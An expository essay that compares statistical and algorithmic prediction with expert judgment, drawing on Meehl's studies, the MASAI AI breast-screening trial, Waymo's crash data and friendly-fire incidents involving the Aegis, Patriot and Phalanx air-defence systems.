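In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts about a person and forms an opinion, while statistical prediction uses a formula or table derived from earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how well a student would do in training. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

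Meehl compared ways of combining facts, and people can still collect those facts. For example, the formula can use a psychologist's rating of how hostile a patient seemed in an interview.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled the later research, covering 136 studies of human behavior and of medical and psychological diagnosis. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. By one count, 8 studies clearly favored the experts, about half of the other 128 clearly favored the formula, and the rest were ties. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that "not more than 5 percent" of the studies favored the expert. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Grove and Meehl suspected that the eight exceptions were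 due partly to chance and partly to the experts having more information than the formula.

About half the studies were ties, so it is more accurate to say that formulas usually match experts and often beat them. Doctors also do better in some kinds of diagnosis than Grove's averages suggest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that diagnostic rules were rarely superior to doctors. No rule both missed a smaller share of the sick and cleared more people of disease than doctors did, so the choice was generally between more misses and more false alarms. Doctors may do better in diagnosis because they can see much in an examination that a rule with a few inputs leaves out, whereas someone predicting a parolee's behavior cannot observe it in advance.

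### Dawes's crude formulas

Most of these formulas are simple. A typical one adds up a few measures:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

Each z is how many standard deviations the person is above or below average on one measure, and each w is that measure's weight. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes tried much cruder weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

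One of Dawes's examples concerned psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee had rated them as applicants, and faculty members rated them again a few years later. To predict the later ratings, Dawes used only a test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college. A correlation of 0 with the later ratings would mean that a method was useless, and 1 that it was perfect.

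| Method of prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Formula imitating the committee | 0.25 |
| Random weights, with only the direction of each measure correct | 0.39 |
| Weights fitted to some students and tested on others | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

Adding the three measures with equal weights worked best. Good applicants tend to score well on all three, so changing the weights does not change the ranking much. Weights fitted to a small group also reflect chance patterns that do not recur in the next group. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements, so even his crude formulas depended on human knowledge.

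The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee. Later ratings existed only for students it had admitted, so it got no credit for rejecting applicants who would have failed. Comparisons involving parole boards and bail judges have the same problem, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

### Noise

The second row of the table helps explain why formulas predict better than experts. To build that formula, a statistician fits the weights to the committee's ratings and ignores how the students turned out. The formula therefore reproduces the committee's general policy, including its mistaken beliefs, but always gives the same score to applicants with the same figures. The committee sometimes scored such applicants differently, and removing that inconsistency was enough to improve the predictions.

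Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. At one insurance company, they had underwriters price the same cases independently. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55 percent, while executives had expected about 10 percent. The same person's judgments can also vary from one day to the next.

Noise adds to error separately from bias, which is the average tendency to be too high or too low:

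mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a formula for estimating repair times is always 6 days too high. Its mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 6² + 0², or 36. Mechanics whose estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 10 days have a mean squared error of 0² + 10², or 100, so the formula is more accurate than a single mechanic. But averaging four mechanics' independent estimates divides the variance by four, which reduces their error to 25, lower than the formula's.

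That result requires independent judgments. Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team were watching the same movement after the same radio intercepts, so their agreement added less than it seemed to.

Consistency also doesn't protect against bias, since a formula repeats its mistakes. Some newer software is inconsistent, because a generative AI model can answer the same question differently when a user rewords it.

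### The broken-leg exception

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies on Friday night, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see that the prediction is now wrong.

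A broken leg in this sense is a definite fact that the formula lacks and that clearly changes the answer, such as a radio report that a friendly patrol has changed its route. A feeling that the case is somehow different does not count. Meehl feared that experts would find broken legs in too many cases, and he advised them to overrule the formula very seldom.

Studies of real decisions mostly support him. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who saw a risk algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar result at 15 companies that used a job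 test. Managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

Weather forecasters are an exception. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that meteorologists at the US National Weather Service improved the accuracy of computer forecasts by about 25 percent for rain and about 10 percent for temperature. They could see patterns in the maps that the models of the time handled badly, and they learned within a day or so whether each change had helped. Bail judges get much less feedback, and none about the people they keep in jail.

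### The MASAI breast screening trial

The formulas in Meehl's studies used facts that people had already recorded. Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, requires finding the relevant facts in an image, which is closer to what targeting software does. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over part of this work.

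Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
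2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to read the image without the marks first and then switch them on.
4. If an examination was in the riskiest 1 percent, radiologists were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
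5. A radiologist made the decision, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The human baseline was strong, since 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year and women without AI support got the full double reading. The ground truth came from pathology reports and a cancer registry, so it did not depend on the software's output or the radiologists' judgment. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, which could have affected how carefully they read.

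The full results came in two stages. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
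| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with almost no increase in false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in detection was 9 to 51 percent. A smaller trial would probably have been inconclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

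Because the base rate of cancer in screening is low, about 70 percent of the women recalled had no cancer, even with AI support and a specificity of 98.5 percent. Screening can tolerate this because a false alarm leads to more tests, which usually correct the error.

Detection at screening is a surrogate measure, however, because finding a tumor helps a woman only if it would otherwise have harmed her. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which include the tumors that screening missed. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This narrowly met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, which allowed an increase of up to 20 percent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, treats the result as confirming AI's role in screening,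 although it notes that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than radiologists without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in their group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumors, which leaves about 65 of the extra detections to explain. Some may be due to chance, and some may be slow tumors that would have turned up at a later screening. Others may be tumors that would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive type of early, noninvasive tumor did not increase, so harmless tumors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The trial did not measure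 whether fewer women died.

MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, not AI on its own, since at least one radiologist read every examination. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which got the standard reading instead. The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from the risk scores, the marks on the images or the instruction to recall the riskiest cases.

Evidence is less favorable for AI that reads mammograms without a radiologist. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies that used a measure called AUC, the chance that a reader ranks a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. In reader studies, where radiologists interpret a test set of images, AI scored 0.87 on ordinary mammograms and radiologists scored 0.81. But AI and radiologists performed about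 equally well in studies that used the radiologists' original readings of consecutive women in real screening programs. Test sets usually contain far more cancers than real screening does, and radiologists may read differently when their readings won't affect a patient's care.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A federal order requires it to report even minor collisions. In 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers do not report most collisions this minor to the police, so comparing the number of reports would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

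Waymo adjusts for this and other differences on its safety data page:

- It compares only crashes of similar severity, such as those that injured someone or set off an airbag.
- Because US regulators estimate that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes, it raises the human injury rate accordingly. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
- It excludes freeways and uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
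- It counts vehicles in crashes on both sides of the comparison. If two drivers collide after 100 miles each, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent. The rate of airbag crashes was also 82 percent lower. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95 percent lower, but this figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about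 85 to 99 percent, even if the benchmark is exact.

These are the company's own figures. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*.

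In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, released an independent check as a preprint, *Rise of the machines*. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported incident involving a driverless car and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than raising the human crash rate. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent), and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

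| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Area of the human benchmark | Counties served, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives | Whole urbanized areas |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two methods give very different crash rates but almost the same reduction. That is good evidence that Waymo's advantage is real, although the close match is partly luck. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues' area also includes Oakland and other places around the bay, where driving is probably less dangerous than on the dense streets Waymo serves.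 Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate for crashes of all severities in San Francisco was only 35 percent lower than the human rate.

### Empty cars and reports written by the operator

A car with nobody inside has no occupants to injure, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), another preprint, estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison with human drivers across all companies with driverless cars. Among the crashes it compared, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 percent, which removed about 42 percent of the gap.

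Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer to doubts about whether Waymo's cars crash less, but it does not show how much of the fall in injuries comes from better driving.

Descriptions of these crashes come from the companies that operate the cars. Jang used a language model to extract facts from them and compared its answers with separately recorded data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answers, based on the companies' accounts, matched in only 7. Jang therefore relied on the contact data for rear-end crashes. Even in those data, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas the ratio for human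 drivers is one to one.

### What the driving comparison leaves out

Waymo's cars can contact a person at a remote center for help in uncommon situations, and the company says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Its safety record therefore reflects both the software and the people who assist it. The federal data do not distinguish between remote advice and remote driving, and the crash figures do not show how many accidents this help prevented.

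Waymo's cars have also driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The mileage data for human drivers cannot be adjusted for time of day. Waymo's results may not apply to other companies, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Its former rival Cruise, which did not publish enough, took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

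The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so the comparison can show whether Waymo makes today's streets safer, but not whether it drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo's newer cars do not explain the result. A study that Waymo cites, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, found that Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those of all drivers and 90 percent lower than those of people driving recent models.

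Waymo has also driven too few miles for a comparison of deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data, one human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, about six Waymo vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the company's 271 million miles. Even if there had been only two, chance could explain the difference. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without any fatal crash to show that it does no worse than human drivers.

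### Repeated cases and known outcomes

Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts such as firefighters make decisions, had long disagreed about how far to trust intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is reliable only where events follow regular patterns and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them. The same conditions allow engineers to build good automation and correct it. Statistical prediction, mammography and driving all involve many thousands of similar cases whose outcomes usually become known, which is often not true of war.

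The three fields differ in how quickly and completely they get feedback on their decisions. A car's sensors record a collision at once, and the company can change the software before the next release. A screening program learns of a false alarm within weeks, but it depends on a cancer registry to learn of a missed cancer, which may take two years. A university never learns how its rejected applicants would have done, so a formula fitted to its records can misjudge the same kinds of applicants for decades.

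Slow feedback can also arrive after the product has changed. MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Those results apply to version 1.7.0 of one company's software, used on images from one manufacturer's machines. A hospital that buys an AI system today may well get a later version.

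## Air combat and missile defence

Shooting down a missile comes closer than most military tasks to the civilian work that machines do well. Radar can measure the target's path, physics predicts much of the rest, and software can repeat the calculation many times a second. People often have too little time to do it themselves. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile beyond the horizon, which limits its range to about

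range in km = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in meters. An antenna 16 meters above the sea can detect a missile flying at 4 meters from about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 82 seconds later. A supersonic missile flying at 850 meters a second arrives in 29.

Automation also works better when targets look different from everything else in the sky. A ballistic missile falling from the edge of space moves several times faster than any airliner, so few harmless objects resemble it. Cruise missiles and drones are harder to identify because they fly lower, among friendly jets and civilian traffic.

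### From detection to firing

An engagement has five steps:

1. Detect: the radar picks up an echo, and software discards echoes from waves, rain and birds.
2. Track: successive echoes give the object's position, course and speed, from which the software predicts where it will be next.
3. Classify: the software or the crew compares the track with known threats and sends a radio query known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code.
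4. Assign: the software ranks the threats and chooses a weapon and a moment to fire.
5. Fire: the weapon launches, and the system checks whether it needs a second shot.

Most of this is calculation, but classification can depend on facts that radar does not supply. An aircraft that does not answer may be hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder.

The US Navy's Aegis system, carried on cruisers and destroyers, and the Army's truck-mounted Patriot link radars and computers to defensive missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares their operating modes. The table also includes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is the last defense on many warships.

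| Mode | Who decides to fire | How a person can prevent or stop the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Auto SM | The crew, after the software flags a threat | By not firing |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | The software, within limits the crew has set | By halting the engagement |
| Patriot, semiautomatic | The crew, after the software ranks the threats | By withholding approval |
| Patriot, automatic | The software | By halting the engagement or aborting the missile in flight |
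| Phalanx, automatic | The software | By ordering it to hold fire |

The Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second at targets within roughly a mile. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the software corrects the aim to bring them together, a method called closed-loop control. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last 1,500 meters in five seconds, so the crew must decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode.

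Crews have set the Phalanx, a ship's missile-defence gun, to both standby and automatic mode, with bad results each way. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds struck the Missouri. The gun has also worked as intended, as in January 2024, when one on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship.

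In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This harm depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. A Phalanx is hard to correct in time, but its short range limits the harm. Patriot missiles reach much farther, so a mistake can kill the crew of an aircraft many miles away. Scharre argues that requiring approval for each shot acts as a fail-safe, because a person can halt a malfunctioning weapon before it fires again.

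### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), about seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, who was concentrating on the gunboats, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

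Aegis measured the airliner's flight accurately, but the crew misidentified the aircraft. The official inquiry contradicts Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that people had to identify the type of aircraft Aegis was tracking, and that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so.

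The misidentification began when an operator sent an IFF query and received a single reply in a code that Iranian F-14s used. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and its range setting did not move with the airliner, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the airliner kept that label even though the code never appeared again.

A petty officer then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending and speeding up toward the ship, while the readout at his station showed it climbing. Medical experts suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that contradicts what they expect. The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable.

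The equipment and the organization made these errors more likely. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so officers had to check a separate readout. The captain had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer had taken over the vacant post, which removed a check on incoming reports. Standing orders also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

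The two senior commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft nine miles away that ignored warnings could still attack from a higher altitude. If Crist was right, a clearer display might have saved the airliner. By Crowe's reasoning, the captain needed better evidence of the aircraft's identity, which neither Aegis nor his crew could give him in time.

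Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. He said the airliner was diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at over 500 mph. The inquiry found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at 400 to 475 mph, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data and misread it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews twice acted on classifications that were wrong.

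On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. The Patriot system's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on the ones Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

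The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A correct reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shot. The battery could also have used a simpler IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only link was a radio relay through a neighboring battery, and it had a poor picture of friendly traffic.

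Breaking Defense reports that Patriot fired automatically at that stage of the war, but the British inquiry describes a crew that had about a minute to decide and then launched the missile. If the inquiry is correct, a person approved the shot and the fail-safe still did not work, because the Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

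The US investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). This is compatible with the British findings, which put much of the blame on those procedures and rules.

After the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which would give people time for a second look. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes how the safeguard failed:

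1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

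The safeguard required a human action, but the officer did not realize that this action would fire the missile. Hawley says the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

| Source of error | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An operator linked a stray reply to the airliner | Software took a jet for an anti-radiation missile | Software took interference for a ballistic missile |
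| Display and information | Large screens did not show climb or descent | Missing IFF code and weak communications | Displays poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft |
| Training | Officers accepted reports without checking them | Crews learned to trust the system, not to spot false alarms | The director did not anticipate an automatic launch |
| Doctrine | Ships assumed aircraft from Iran were enemies | Self-defense rules did not protect a misclassified jet | Automatic mode stayed on while launchers were on standby |

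In the same war, a US pilot made a similar mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

### Patriot's error rate

The panel still judged Patriot's missile defense in 2003 a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas; eight of those engagements succeeded and one probably did. Crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the 11 engagements were friendly fire, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

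Coalition aircraft also flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one chance to misidentify a friendly aircraft, Patriot avoided the mistake 99.995 percent of the time. The two percentages describe the same two shootdowns but differ so much because the base rate of enemy missiles was low, with more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control but acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation. Tighter control can also keep a system from firing in time. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot fire only with its specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. The order led to no missed intercepts only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

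Patriot's worst miss came from arithmetic. In February 1991 a Scud missile struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The US audit, which The Register (2004) quotes, blamed the software. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a slightly inaccurate binary value for 0.1. Each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous operation the battery had counted 3.6 million ticks, so the error was

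3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched the wrong area and lost the missile. No operator could have seen this error in the track, though restarting the computer would have removed it.

### What organization adds

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have similar automatic modes, but the two services used them differently. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy favored human decisions and involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track even when the software could do it. A Navy manual from 1991 warned that IFF might be faulty, but it also told crews who were short of time and had no correct reply to assume that the contact was an enemy.

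Hawley thinks the Army should have expected the shootdowns. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the guidance was not to use its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been hostile. The Army gained confidence from Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 and then reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about this approach in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the 2003 inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

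Training also focused too much on ballistic missiles. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had concentrated on them for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

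He contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carrier flight decks and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, writes that these organizations study near misses, look for more than one explanation of an event, practice handling surprises and let any member stop the work. Dietterich cites a book in which Scharre reports that the Navy adopted such practices on Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes disaster.

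These practices did not prevent another shootdown. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down. The two aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser fired a second missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

The investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025, found faults in equipment and organization. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing, and that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was down. Other ships had the same IFF software problem, a potential common-cause failure. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group it was defending, and its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Marine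 Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training. Investigators held the captain responsible, concluding that the information available to him did not justify firing.

Good organization probably reduces such errors, but the Navy's record cannot show by how much. For decades, Aegis ships fired few defensive missiles in combat, so their crews had few opportunities to make them.

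Not every friendly-fire loss is a failure of automation. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, though Kuwait also operates Patriot, another obvious possible cause.

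### AI in air combat

In air combat, a machine faces an opponent that responds to what it does. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which it flew huge numbers of simulated fights and adjusted its behavior according to the results.

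The contest's rules suited the software. The aircraft fought one against one at close range with guns only, and scored by keeping the opponent within a narrow cone ahead of the nose. Neither side had to identify the enemy. The program received the exact position and motion of both aircraft instead of relying on imperfect sensors, while the pilot had to follow his opponent through a virtual-reality headset, without the physical sensations of flight. The program also made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid pilots to make in training.

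Five straight wins are also a small sample. The program's true chance of winning a round could be as low as about 55 percent, by the calculation behind the rule of three, and this estimate applies only to this pilot under these rules.

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. AI programs first flew it in December 2022 and flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, engineers made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights.

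These flights were good evidence that AI could control a fighter under real flying conditions and obey training rules. The public cannot tell from them whether AI fights better than people, because officials did not disclose who won. The flights also involved no live weapons, and the opponent was cooperating in a safety-controlled exercise. The AI did not have to identify an enemy, and neither does Auto GCAS.

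In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested AI in combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles. Their program flew a Gripen E on three flights in May and June, once against another real Gripen, and signalled to the safety pilot when to fire. These tests were closer to modern air combat than a gun duel is, but the aircraft fired no missiles and the companies were reporting on their own product. In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a live missile in Australia. The test showed that an uncrewed aircraft could deliver the weapon, but because crewed aircraft took part and supplied targeting data, it did not show that the MQ-28's software could choose whom to attack.

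### Interception claims

A published interception rate for missile defense depends on what the defender counts, even though each interceptor either stops a missile or does not. Suppose an enemy launches 200 missiles, of which 20 fail in flight and 60 head for empty ground. The defender engages the other 120 and destroys 100. It could report that it stopped 83 percent of the missiles it engaged, that it stopped 50 percent of those launched, or that 90 percent of those launched did no damage.

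Defenders and outside analysts also disagree about what counts as an interception. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed success in about 80 percent of Patriot engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, and later lowered the figures to 70 and 40 percent. Government auditors found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. For many of the others, the evidence was too poor to show whether the Patriot had succeeded. Scuds often broke up as they fell, and an explosion near the debris could look like a hit even if the warhead continued to the ground. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's studies alongside a video analysis by two MIT scientists, who thought the success rate was very low.

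The 2003 record is more credible because other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements. The Iraqi missiles were also relatively slow and did not break up. Even if all nine interceptions succeeded, the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

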